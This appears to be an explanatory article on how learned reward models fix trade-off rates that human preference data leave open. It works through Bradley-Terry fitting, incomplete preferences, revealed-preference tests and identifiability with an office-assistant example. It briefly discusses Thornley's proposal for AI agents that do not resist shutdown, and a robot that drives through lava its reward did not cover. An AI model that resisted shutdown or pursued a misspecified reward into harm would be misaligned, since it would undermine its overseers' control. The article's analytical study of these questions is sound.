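# Undetermined trade-off rates in learned reward models

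## What a trade-off rate is and where a reward model keeps it

A reward model is a learned function that gives each outcome or answer a number, with higher numbers for what people prefer. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs, then use it to train another AI system or to rank that system's answers. Because one number has to cover everything good and bad about an outcome, the numbers imply trade-off rates, which some authors call exchange rates. A trade-off rate is how much of one outcome makes up for one unit of another, such as how many hours of saved work make up for one exposed private record. The people who label training data seldom state these rates, and their choices are often consistent with a wide range of them, but the trained model still uses a particular one.

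Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model toward the kind people chose. In the standard approach, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), developers first train a reward model on pairwise comparisons and then use its scores as the signal for reinforcement learning. A developer can also skip reinforcement learning, generate several answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

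### From choices to scores

The usual way to fit a reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which began as a way of rating players from the results of their games. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each player has a score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a reward model the "players" are answers or outcomes, and a rater's choice decides the game:

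P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward. Equivalently, the assumption is that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, each is equally likely to be chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Fitting adjusts r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and lowers the average penalty step by step. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 has a penalty of 0.31, while the same pair ranked incorrectly by the same gap has a penalty of 1.31. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this penalty as the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data. As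 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, each pair changes the model in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes it.

The function r is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version in which a small linear layer computes this number from the network's final internal state. These models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

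Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the formula assumes when the randomness comes from the raters. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. The differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. The first assumption matters most for trade-offs, since a true score for every outcome would imply a true trade-off rate.

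Sun and colleagues also explain why a reward model has to generalise so much. On a public platform where people compare chatbots, 130 systems were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each system in over 26,000 comparisons on average. That is enough data to give every system its own score. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each answer appears once, against one rival, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. Developers therefore make the score a function of the answer's features, so whatever the model learns from one pair carries over to answers that no rater has seen and to trade-offs that no rater has considered.

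### The rate as a ratio

An invented example, with invented numbers, makes this concrete. A company wants an assistant that automates office work. Some shortcuts save staff time but expose private records to people who should not see them. The reward model attends to two features:

Reward = a × hours saved − b × private records exposed

Both a and b are positive. Doing nothing saves no hours and exposes no records, so it scores zero. When the reward is a weighted sum like this one, fitting the Bradley-Terry model reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

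Exposing one more record costs b points, and saving one more hour earns a points. Getting back to the original score after exposing a record therefore takes b/a hours. This ratio is the trade-off rate k = b/a, in hours per record. With a = 0.5 and b = 3, for instance, six hours make up for one record. It helps to rewrite the reward with k in view:

Reward = a × (hours saved − k × records exposed)

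The rate k alone now settles which offers score above zero, while a only stretches or shrinks the scores.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies a and b alike, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither weight. The constant also cancels out of every gap between scores, so the predicted choice frequencies stay the same. Fang and colleagues therefore describe the scores as identifiable (fixed by enough data) only up to an additive constant. Statisticians choose that constant by convention, for example by setting one option's score to zero, as the example does for doing nothing. Multiplication does change the frequencies. With k = 4 and a = 0.5, an offer of 6 hours for one record scores 1, and the formula predicts that raters accept it 73% of the time. Doubling both weights raises the prediction to 88% but leaves the rate at 4 hours per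 record. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding results for sequential tasks. They show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves error-free comparisons unchanged, whereas comparisons with Bradley-Terry-style noise carry information about the rewards' scale.

In language-model training the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, because the data usually compare only answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a raw reward score should not be read as an absolute utility. Unlike a score of 4.2 by itself, a rate of 6 hours per record has a meaning that someone in the company could object to.

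Economists who study consumer choice rely on the same property. *logitr* (Helveston, 2023) describes models in which infinitely many combinations of weights and noise levels produce identical choice probabilities, so the fitted weights have only relative meaning and no units. Dividing the weight on a product feature by the negative of the weight on price gives the buyer's willingness to pay for that feature, in currency. This figure does not depend on the noise level, so analysts can compare it across data sets, which they cannot do with the weights themselves. In the running example, hours saved take the place of money. An auditor comparing two reward models should likewise compare their rates, since the raw scores may be on unrelated scales.

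### When the reward curves

A reward need not be a weighted sum. For example, the tenth hour saved may be worth less than the first. The trade-off rate at a given outcome is then how fast the reward falls as records increase, divided by how fast it rises as hours saved increase. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a platform for evaluating AI models, uses it to weigh performance against drawbacks such as memory use. The paper defines it as the negative of the slope of an indifference curve, which is a line through all the options with equal utility.

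Suppose the reward were log(1 + hours) − records, with the natural logarithm. The slope in hours is 1/(1 + hours) and the slope in records is −1, so the rate is 1 + hours. An outcome with 2 hours saved has a rate of 3 hours per record, and an outcome with 9 hours saved has a rate of 10. These figures hold only for small steps, and records come in whole units. Starting from 2 hours saved, it takes about 5.2 more hours to make up for one record, because each added hour adds less reward than the one before. So anyone reporting a rate from a curved reward needs to state the starting point and the step size.

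A reward model used only for ranking still has a trade-off rate. Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best answer requires only the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well. None of these transformations changes the trade-off rate. Replacing every score r with g(r), where g is smooth and has a positive slope everywhere, multiplies both slopes in the rate by g′(r), which cancels in their ratio. The rate therefore depends only on the ordering.

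Few large reward models contain a and b as numbers that anyone could look up. The last layer is a weighted sum, but its inputs are thousands of internal quantities, and there may be none that correspond to hours or records. The rate is implicit in how the score changes with the described outcome. An auditor can still find it without looking inside the model, by adding a record to the description and then adding hours until the score returns to its old value.

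### Six hours for one record

In the example, a rater refuses to give up one record for 3 hours but agrees to give one up for 10. These two choices don't determine whether the model should give up one record for 6 hours.

The rater's answers leave this open, since any k between 3 and 10 agrees with both of them. The model will return a score for the offer all the same. Here are three possible models, all with a = 0.5:

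| Rate k (hours per record) | Score, 3 hours | Score, 6 hours | Score, 10 hours | Predicted chance of accepting 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +3.0 | 73% |
| 6 | −1.5 | 0 | +2.0 | 50% |
| 8 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 27% |

All three models give the 3-hour offer a negative score and the 10-hour offer a positive one. A common check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, which *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends along with calibration and downstream behaviour. If the held-back offers were for 2 hours and 12 hours, all three models would have perfect accuracy. But an assistant that receives a thousand separate 6-hour offers and accepts any that score above zero would expose a thousand records with k = 4 and none with k = 8.

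The difference does no harm where such offers never arise. An assistant that only gets 2-hour and 12-hour offers would behave identically under all three models. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity in a reward is unproblematic when all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. But a developer rarely knows in advance which offers an assistant will get.

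### When the rater prefers neither

So far the example has assumed that the rater would have an answer about 6 hours if asked, but perhaps the rater would not. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference, as part of a proposal for AI agents that do not resist being switched off. Thornley counts someone as preferring X to Y if they would reliably choose X over Y. Someone who would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y lacks a preference between them.

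A person who lacks a preference may be indifferent. Thornley's illustration is two identical envelopes with three dollar bills in each: add a dollar to either envelope and you prefer that one. Any improvement, however slight, settles an indifferent person's choice. Or the person may have a preferential gap, which means that they prefer neither option and that some slight improvement or worsening fails to settle the choice. Thornley's example is a career as an accountant against a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries you prefer neither, and another dollar on the accountant's salary changes nothing. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete preferences. (The more usual definitions start from weak preference, "at least as good as", instead of from choice. Thornley shows that the two sets of definitions coincide if weak preference is transitive and the options are varied enough.)

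Suppose the rater finds both 6 hours and 6.5 hours, each with one record exposed, neither better nor worse than nothing, although 6.5 hours is plainly better than 6 with the same exposure. This is a preferential gap, and no value of k reproduces it, because a tie at 6 hours requires k = 6 and a tie at 6.5 hours requires k = 6.5. A model with k = 6 and a = 0.5 scores the 6.5-hour offer at +0.25 and predicts that raters accept it 56% of the time, a mild preference that this rater does not have.

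A more flexible reward function would not help if it still returned a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a scalar reward cannot represent incomplete preferences, and cites experimental work from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have them. A reward model can only rank two outcomes or tie them, and a small change to one outcome, such as an extra half hour, would always break the tie.

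### Three questions about one rate

It is easy to run together whether a true rate exists, whether the data reveal it, and which rate the model uses.

Philosophers disagree about whether a true rate exists. The rater's hesitation has the form of what Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B were not equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Some reject the conclusion and hold that the options have a definite order we don't know; on that view, the example has a true k that the rater doesn't know. Others, including John Broome, attribute the hesitation to vagueness in "better than", so that it is indeterminate which of the ordinary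 relations holds. Chang thinks that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Still others accept that some options are simply incomparable. The rater's behaviour at 6 and 6.5 hours is consistent with all of these views, so watching more raters hesitate is unlikely to decide between them.

Even where a true rate exists, the data may not determine it. Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can fit the same source of data equally well, even with unlimited data. Conversely, suppose there is no true rate, and raters who must pick something accept the 6-hour offer half the time. With enough of these answers, along with refusals at 3 hours and acceptances at 10, a Bradley-Terry fit could return a k near 6 with a small margin of error. That small margin would not be evidence that the raters had any rate in mind.

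A reward model is a function, so it has a definite trade-off rate for any given outcome and step, provided its score responds to both goods. Anyone with access can find that rate by querying the model. The true rate might be 7 hours per record, the data might allow anything from 3 to 10, and the trained model might use 4. The model would then accept the 6-hour offer, which it should refuse at the true rate, yet it would still be consistent with both of the rater's answers.

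## Check what consistency alone settles

Suppose the office assistant in the example agrees to expose one record to save 4 hours in one task, but refuses to expose one record to save 8 hours in another. Over the two tasks, the company saves 4 hours and exposes one record. The opposite choices would have saved 4 more hours with the same exposure. No trade-off rate k explains both of the assistant's choices, because accepting 4 hours requires k to be at most 4 and refusing 8 hours requires it to be at least 8.

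Consistency, which some authors call coherence, requires that choices not contradict one another in this way. An auditor can check it without knowing the right rate, so it is an attractive place to start, but it rules out much less than one might hope.

### One rate across tasks, but any rate

The two offers allow four plans:

| Plan | Hours saved | Records exposed | Rates that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
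| Accept both | 12 | 2 | k below 4 |
| Accept only the 8-hour offer | 8 | 1 | k between 4 and 8 |
| Accept only the 4-hour offer | 4 | 1 | none |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | k above 8 |

A plan is dominated if some other available plan is better in one respect and worse in none. Only the third plan is dominated, and each of the others is best for some rate. So consistency requires only that the assistant use the same positive rate for both tasks. The range from 3 to 10 hours per record in the example comes entirely from the rater's two answers.

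*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and passes over a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money. Unless he wastes lives like this, his choices must fit some single price per life. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only for options that are small relative to the budget, since Robert may have to skip a good option that he cannot afford. If Robert takes every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as they fit $590,000. Yudkowsky says the argument does not settle how much to value one thing relative to another.

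The argument also works without a shared budget. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, which loses fruit however much she values an orange.

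Whether choices count as consistent depends on how one describes the outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that rates that history above all others. In a more ordinary case, if the first task exposes a lunch order and the second exposes a medical file, it makes sense to accept the first exposure for 4 hours and refuse the second for 8. Swapping those choices is a pure gain only if the two records matter equally and an hour is worth the same in both tasks. An auditor has to decide which differences between tasks matter before running any consistency test.

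### Afriat's theorem

With two offers, anyone can find the contradiction by hand. For larger sets of choices, economists use a test based on a theorem that Afriat published in 1967, about a buyer who chooses quantities of several goods at given prices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its extensions.

To fit the example to this setting, imagine that the assistant has a budget of credits and spends it on protecting records and saving hours. (Counting protected records instead of exposed ones makes more of each good better.) In task A it has 30 credits, and protecting a record costs 1 credit while saving an hour costs 3. In task B it has 20 credits, and each good costs 1 credit per unit. These are the prices from an example in Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, rescaled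 to give whole numbers. Here are three possible buyers:

| Buyer | Purchase in task A | Purchase in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours-first (10% of budget on records) | 3 records, 9 hours | 2 records, 18 hours |
| Privacy-first (90% of budget on records) | 27 records, 1 hour | 18 records, 2 hours |
| Switcher (hours-first in A, privacy-first in B) | 3 records, 9 hours | 18 records, 2 hours |

Economists call the first two Cobb-Douglas buyers. Each maximises a utility of the form records^α × hours^(1−α), and so spends a share α of the budget on records, whatever the prices.

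The test starts from what a purchase reveals. In task A the switcher spends 30 credits on 3 records and 9 hours, although 18 records and 2 hours would have cost only 24. The switcher therefore reveals a strict preference for the first bundle, since the spare 6 credits could have bought more on top of the second. If the second bundle had cost exactly 30, the purchase would have revealed only that the first is at least as good. In general, a buyer who chooses bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ reveals a preference for it over any bundle xˢ with

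pᵗ·xˢ ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ

and the preference is strict if xˢ costs strictly less. (The dot stands for the total cost, price times quantity added up over the goods.)

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain in which the buyer prefers the first bundle to the second, the second to the third and so on, and then strictly prefers the last to the first. The switcher violates it. In task B they spend 20 credits on 18 records and 2 hours, when their task A bundle would have cost 12, so they strictly prefer each bundle to the other. The hours-first buyer passes. In task B they could have afforded their task A bundle, but in task A their task B bundle would have cost 56 credits, so their choice in task A doesn't show that they prefer that bundle to the task B one. The privacy-first buyer also passes, with the roles of the two tasks reversed.

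Anyone who maximises a utility that rises with each good must satisfy GARP, because a forbidden chain would make some bundle better than itself. What Afriat proved is the converse, that for any finite set of purchases satisfying GARP there is a utility function that explains them all. The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uᵗ, and a positive λᵗ for how much utility one more credit would be worth there. They have to satisfy the Afriat inequalities for every pair of purchases:

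uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

For the hours-first buyer, let the utility of the task A purchase be zero. At task A's prices, the task B bundle costs 26 credits more than the task A bundle, so the utility of the task B purchase can be at most 26 times task A's λ. At task B's prices, the task B bundle costs 8 credits more, so its utility must be at least 8 times task B's λ. If both λs equal 1, any utility from 8 to 26 works. For the switcher, the inequalities require each purchase to have a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. Dziewulski and colleagues prove that a solution exists whenever the purchases satisfy GARP, and a computer can find one by linear programming.

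From any solution, one can write down a utility function for all bundles, including those that the buyer never considered:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

If the task B purchase has utility 10, this gives the smaller of (records + 3 × hours − 30) and (records + hours − 10). The first expression is smaller below 10 hours, where a third of an hour makes up for one record. The second is smaller above 10 hours, where it takes one hour. But the purchases don't determine the utility of the task B purchase. If it is 20 instead, the rate changes at 15 hours. For an outcome with 12 hours saved, the function that changes at 10 hours has a rate of 1 hour per record, and the one that changes at 15 has a rate of 1/3. Both functions explain both purchases perfectly, as does the buyer's actual Cobb-Douglas utility.

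Two conditions matter in practice. The first is that more of each good is better, or at least that some small change always improves a bundle. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without such a condition, a constant utility fits every data set, because a buyer who cares about nothing might buy anything. The second is that at least one good is divisible. If every good comes in whole units, as records do, a perfectly consistent buyer can violate GARP by leaving credits unspent when they can't buy another unit. Hours avoid this problem because a buyer can always spend leftover credits on a few more minutes.

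### A perfect score at very different rates

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real choices often violate it slightly. The usual measure of how severe the violations are is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences and so breaks circles. The CCEI is the highest e at which no circle remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

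The switcher scores 0.8. In task A the rejected bundle would have cost 24 of the 30 credits, or 80%, and in task B 12 of the 20, or 60%. The circle needs both comparisons, so it breaks as soon as e falls below 0.8.

Echenique argues that the switcher's score should not be read as wasting 20% of the budget. Waste means that the buyer could have reached the same level of welfare for less, but no utility function explains the switcher's choices, so it is unclear what welfare would be. The score is also a poor guide to how unstable a buyer is. In Echenique's example, Bob alternates between the two spending patterns and Alice departs from her usual one in only one period out of ten, yet both score 0.8. The money pump index, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reviews together with the CCEI, can be read more literally, as the amount of money that someone could extract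 from the buyer by exploiting a violation.

The hours-first and privacy-first buyers both score exactly 1. For a Cobb-Douglas buyer, the number of hours that make up for one record is

k = α/(1 − α) × hours/records

When a buyer has equal quantities of the two goods, the second factor is 1. The hours-first buyer's rate is then 0.1/0.9, or 1/9 of an hour (under seven minutes) per record. The privacy-first buyer's rate is 9 hours per record, which is 81 times as high. Buyers who spent 1% and 99% on records would also both score 1, and their rates would differ by a factor of 9,801.

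Suppose each buyer has 10 protected records and 10 saved hours, and someone offers 6 more hours in exchange for one record. The hours-first buyer accepts. The privacy-first buyer refuses, and would need about 16 more hours to give up a whole record, because the formula's rate of 9 hours per record holds only for small trades. An auditor can't detect this disagreement from the CCEI, even though it is obvious from the purchases.

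The two buyers' rates differ only when compared at the same outcome, so reading the rates off their purchases hides the difference. At their own task B purchases, both have a rate of exactly 1 hour per record, because each keeps buying until the rate matches the ratio of the prices, which is the same for everyone.

### Consistency as a training penalty

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such tests on AI systems. The procedure is to generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and compute a penalty from their inconsistency. For choices from budgets, the penalty is 1 − CCEI. A developer can report the penalty as an evaluation or add it to the training objective. Andrews describes similar penalties for probability estimates and for choices under uncertainty.

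The test needs no labels, only a model's answers, and language models can easily answer large numbers of artificial problems. By Afriat's theorem, choices that satisfy GARP always maximise some utility, so no further test of the same choices could show otherwise. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, since there is no obvious reason for its choices in two different roles to be consistent with each other. Within a role, a developer can describe the same problem in several ways and count any resulting contradictions as violations.

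The CCEI has a technical flaw as a penalty, because it can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. This happens when one comparison in a circle holds only because two bundles cost exactly the same, so that any reduction in e breaks the circle. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions and the model spends its whole budget and responds in each problem only to that problem's prices and income. Money pump indices don't have this flaw, but they can jump when the model's choices change slightly, which makes them awkward to train on.

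Consistency alone does not settle the trade-off rate. Andrews writes that "coherence does not restrict which objective rationalizes behavior", so a model could pass every test with a terrible utility function. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals, not a substitute for them. The switcher, for example, has a penalty of 0.2 and could bring it to zero by becoming either hours-first or privacy-first in both tasks. The rates for these two options differ by a factor of 81, so something else in training would have to determine which rate results.

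There may be nothing to penalise in a reward model. A system that always picks the outcome with the highest score satisfies GARP automatically, as long as the score rises with each good. The three models from the previous section, with rates of 4, 6 and 8 hours per record, would therefore each have a penalty of zero. A penalty would still help if the reward model scored one outcome differently under different descriptions. For example, it might deduct more for "a client's file left open" than for "one private record exposed" when both phrases describe the same event. It would then have two rates for the same trade, and an assistant trained on it could make the kind of exchange that wasted 4 hours.

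### Does consistency require a rate at all?

The argument so far has compared one rate with another, but the rater in the example may have no rate, because they have a preferential gap around 6 hours. If avoiding waste required a complete ranking of outcomes, any sufficiently capable system would have to close such gaps, and a developer might as well close them at the start.

Yudkowsky argues that if nobody can find relative values that explain an agent's trades, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, one that leaves it with less of something it wants and no more of anything else. The Arbital page *Coherence theorems* describes a family of results showing that an agent's behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or the agent incurs some penalty. The page concludes that a very advanced AI will probably look to people as if it had a consistent utility function if its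 development has removed every self-defeating behaviour that people can see.

Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, objects that none of the theorems usually cited establishes this. Some assume completeness, meaning that the agent has no preferential gaps, and others place no constraints on preferences at all. The list on the Arbital page includes examples of both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent's choices maximise expected utility if they satisfy several conditions, including completeness. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes a numerical utility function on outcomes, which already contains a trade-off rate. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent betting odds will accept bets that are guaranteed to lose money. That restricts the agent's beliefs about what will happen, but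 it doesn't determine whether 6 hours make up for one record.

Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfying GARP look as if they came from a complete ranking, but a chooser with gaps in their preferences could also make such choices by happening to avoid circles. The test also assumes that the chosen bundle is at least as good as the alternatives, which is doubtful when someone picks at random for lack of a preference. Dziewulski and colleagues discuss a weaker test for such cases, which forbids only circles made up entirely of strict revealed preferences. Choices that pass it fit a utility function with a margin of tolerance, meaning that a buyer may choose an option slightly worse than the best one available.

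### From 6.5 hours to 6

A defender of completeness therefore needs a separate argument that gaps do harm, usually a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives one for each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. By its definition, such an argument shows that an otherwise rational agent who violates the axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

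Suppose the assistant shares the rater's gap. It prefers saving 6.5 hours to saving 6 when each plan exposes one record, but it has no preference between either plan and doing nothing. It starts with the 6.5-hour plan. Someone offers to cancel that plan, and the assistant may agree because it does not prefer the plan to doing nothing. Someone then offers the 6-hour plan, and the assistant may agree again because it does not prefer doing nothing to this plan. It would then save half an hour less than under the original plan and still expose one record.

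The pump depends on the gap, so it would not work on an assistant that was merely indifferent. If 6.5 hours for one record were exactly as good as nothing, then 6 hours for one record would be worse than nothing, and the assistant would refuse the second trade.

But this works only if the assistant agrees both times, and its preferences don't require that. To block it, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. By cancelling the plan, the assistant turned down 6.5 hours with one record. The later offer of 6 hours with one record is worse, so under the policy the assistant refuses it and ends up with nothing. By its preferences, that is no worse than what it started with.

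Thornley also argues that following the policy never forces an agent to act against a preference. Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can work out what it would do at each later step. Such an agent never gives up an option if everything it could end up with afterwards is worse. So at each later step, the policy still permits an option that the agent doesn't disprefer. This matters because Gustafsson also has a chapter against resolute choice, the idea that a rational agent can stick to an earlier plan even when it would now prefer something else. The assistant doesn't need resolute choice to refuse the 6-hour offer, because it never preferred that offer to doing nothing.

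The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down and to foresee its trades, and critics of Thornley's argument object to these requirements. In effect, Thornley replaces one assumption about preferences with several about memory, foresight and self-control. Critics also say that an agent following the policy has complete preferences for practical purposes, because each choice it makes within a gap restricts what it can do later.

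The critics have a point in this example. Suppose that the assistant's gap covers every offer from 5 to 8 hours for one record, and that it wants to avoid wasting hours over many separate tasks. It happens to accept an offer of 7 hours. If it later refused 7.5, the company would be worse off than if it had refused 7 and accepted 7.5, so it has to accept every offer above 7. It then happens to refuse an offer of 6 hours, and for the same reason has to refuse every offer below 6. After these two arbitrary choices, only offers between 6 and 7 hours are still open. Someone who saw only its later choices would conclude that it had a rate in that range. A second assistant with the same gap might start by accepting 5.5 hours, and would then have to accept the offer of 6 that the first assistant refused.

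## Work out which rates the data can settle

The consistency requirements allow any positive trade-off rate, so only people's choices in the data can narrow the range. Before anyone trains a model, an auditor can calculate the admissible range, which contains all the rates that agree with both those choices and the consistency requirements.

### From choices to a range

The procedure is to write each choice as an inequality between two scores, keep only the weights that satisfy every inequality, and read off the range of the ratio. In the example, the reward is a × hours saved − b × records exposed, and doing nothing scores zero. The rater's two answers give:

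- Refusing 3 hours for one record means 3a − b < 0, so k = b/a is above 3.
- Accepting 10 hours for one record means 10a − b > 0, so k is below 10.

The admissible range is therefore 3 to 10 hours per record.

Choices between two plans work the same way, because only the differences between the plans count. Suppose the rater also preferred a plan with 12 hours and two exposed records over one with 5 hours and one exposed record. The preferred plan has 7 more hours and one more exposed record, so 7a − b > 0, and the upper end of the range for k would fall to 7. A choice narrows the range only if its threshold falls inside it. Refusing 2 hours for a record would show only that k is above 2, which the auditor already knew, so even ten thousand such refusals would not narrow the range.

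With more than two goods, the ranges depend on one another. Suppose the 10-hour offer had also put one error into a spreadsheet, which lowers the score by c points. If we set a = 1 for convenience, the rater's answers become b > 3 and b + c < 10. A record can then be worth anything from 3 to 10 hours, and the penalty for an error can be anything up to 7 hours, but if a record is worth 8 hours, the penalty must be less than 2. For larger problems, a linear programming solver can find each value's range by minimising and then maximising that value, with a fixed at 1.

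The range also depends on the form of the reward. Under a weighted sum, a rater who accepts 10 hours for one record must also accept 20 hours for two. If later hours may be worth less than earlier ones, the rater might refuse the second offer. If the rater's choices contradict one another, the range is empty, and the auditor needs some account of how raters make mistakes.

### Open values that change no decision

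The rater's answers leave a and b open as well as k, but doubling both weights changes no ranking. When the data narrow the reward to a group of functions without singling one out, Skalse and colleagues call it partially identifiable. They also give a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce with unlimited collection, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as a decision. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

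f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

When the data are the rater's two answers, an assistant that only gets 2-hour and 12-hour offers passes this test, and one that gets 6-hour offers fails.

The effect of scale also depends on how the rewards are used. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behavior of an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring option, but an assistant that chooses at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, will pick the top option more often. Adding a constant to every reward can also matter in tasks of varying length, as a case below shows.

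More data of the same kind would narrow the range in the example if some of the new offers fell between 3 and 10 hours. In the following cases, even unlimited data would not determine the rate.

### Outcomes that never vary in training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours dirt. In use, the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives through it. The environments where she tested the reward had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there.

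The same thing happens in the office if no training task exposes a record. Then b multiplies zero in every score, and the admissible range for k runs from zero to infinity. It also happens if every comparison is between two plans that expose one record each, because b cancels when their scores are compared. A data set can therefore include many exposures but no information about how heavily to penalize them. An auditor should count the pairs whose plans differ in exposures, and how many of those pairs have a plan with both more exposures and more hours saved.

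Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, to be read in the light of where she tested it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that is good by her true standards in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

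A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns the formula's value into a probability for each possible true reward. If no training plan exposes a record, the formula gives the same value for b = 0 as for b = 100, so seeing the written reward doesn't change the assistant's beliefs about b.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues act on this uncertainty by combining the inference with risk-averse planning, which favours plans that do well even under unfavourable candidates for the true reward. In their simulated grid world, the robot goes around the lava, even in versions where Alice built no lava detector and the robot has to work from raw sensor readings. But the robot would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was harmless, because nothing in training distinguishes it from lava.

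### Outcomes that always move together

Suppose every training task exposes one record for each 5 hours it saves. A plan that saves h hours then scores

a × h − b × h/5 = (a − b/5) × h

The data can identify a − b/5, but not a and b separately. If a Bradley-Terry fit on unlimited data gives a − b/5 = 0.2, these weights all fit equally well:

| a | b | Rate k (hours per record) | Score of 4 hours for one record |
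|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | −1 |

If a − b/5 is positive, raters like the package of 5 hours and one record, so k must be below 5. But no amount of data of this kind can distinguish a k of 3 from a k of 4.5, and the model will still have to use some rate when it gets a task with a different mix.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a version of this problem. In training, two sensors always agree about which cells are targets. In the test environment, one sensor classifies some cells as targets and the other classifies them as grass. The written reward happens to rely on only one of the sensors, so a robot that takes it literally drives to those cells. A robot that infers the true reward from the training context treats the disagreement as unresolved and goes to a cell that both sensors classify as a target.

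### Data that leave some changes invisible

Some kinds of data can also hide a difference in reward, even when every outcome varies freely. Skalse and colleagues study tasks with several steps, each of which earns a reward. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, even if there were an unlimited amount of it.

One such change is potential-based shaping. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward of each step

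γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Suppose the assistant opens a shared folder, which exposes one record, and then finishes the work, which saves 8 hours. Let a = 0.5, b = 3 and γ = 1, and let the potential be 2 while the folder is open and zero before and after:

| | Open the folder | Finish the work | Total |
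|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Shaped reward | −1 | +2 | +1 |

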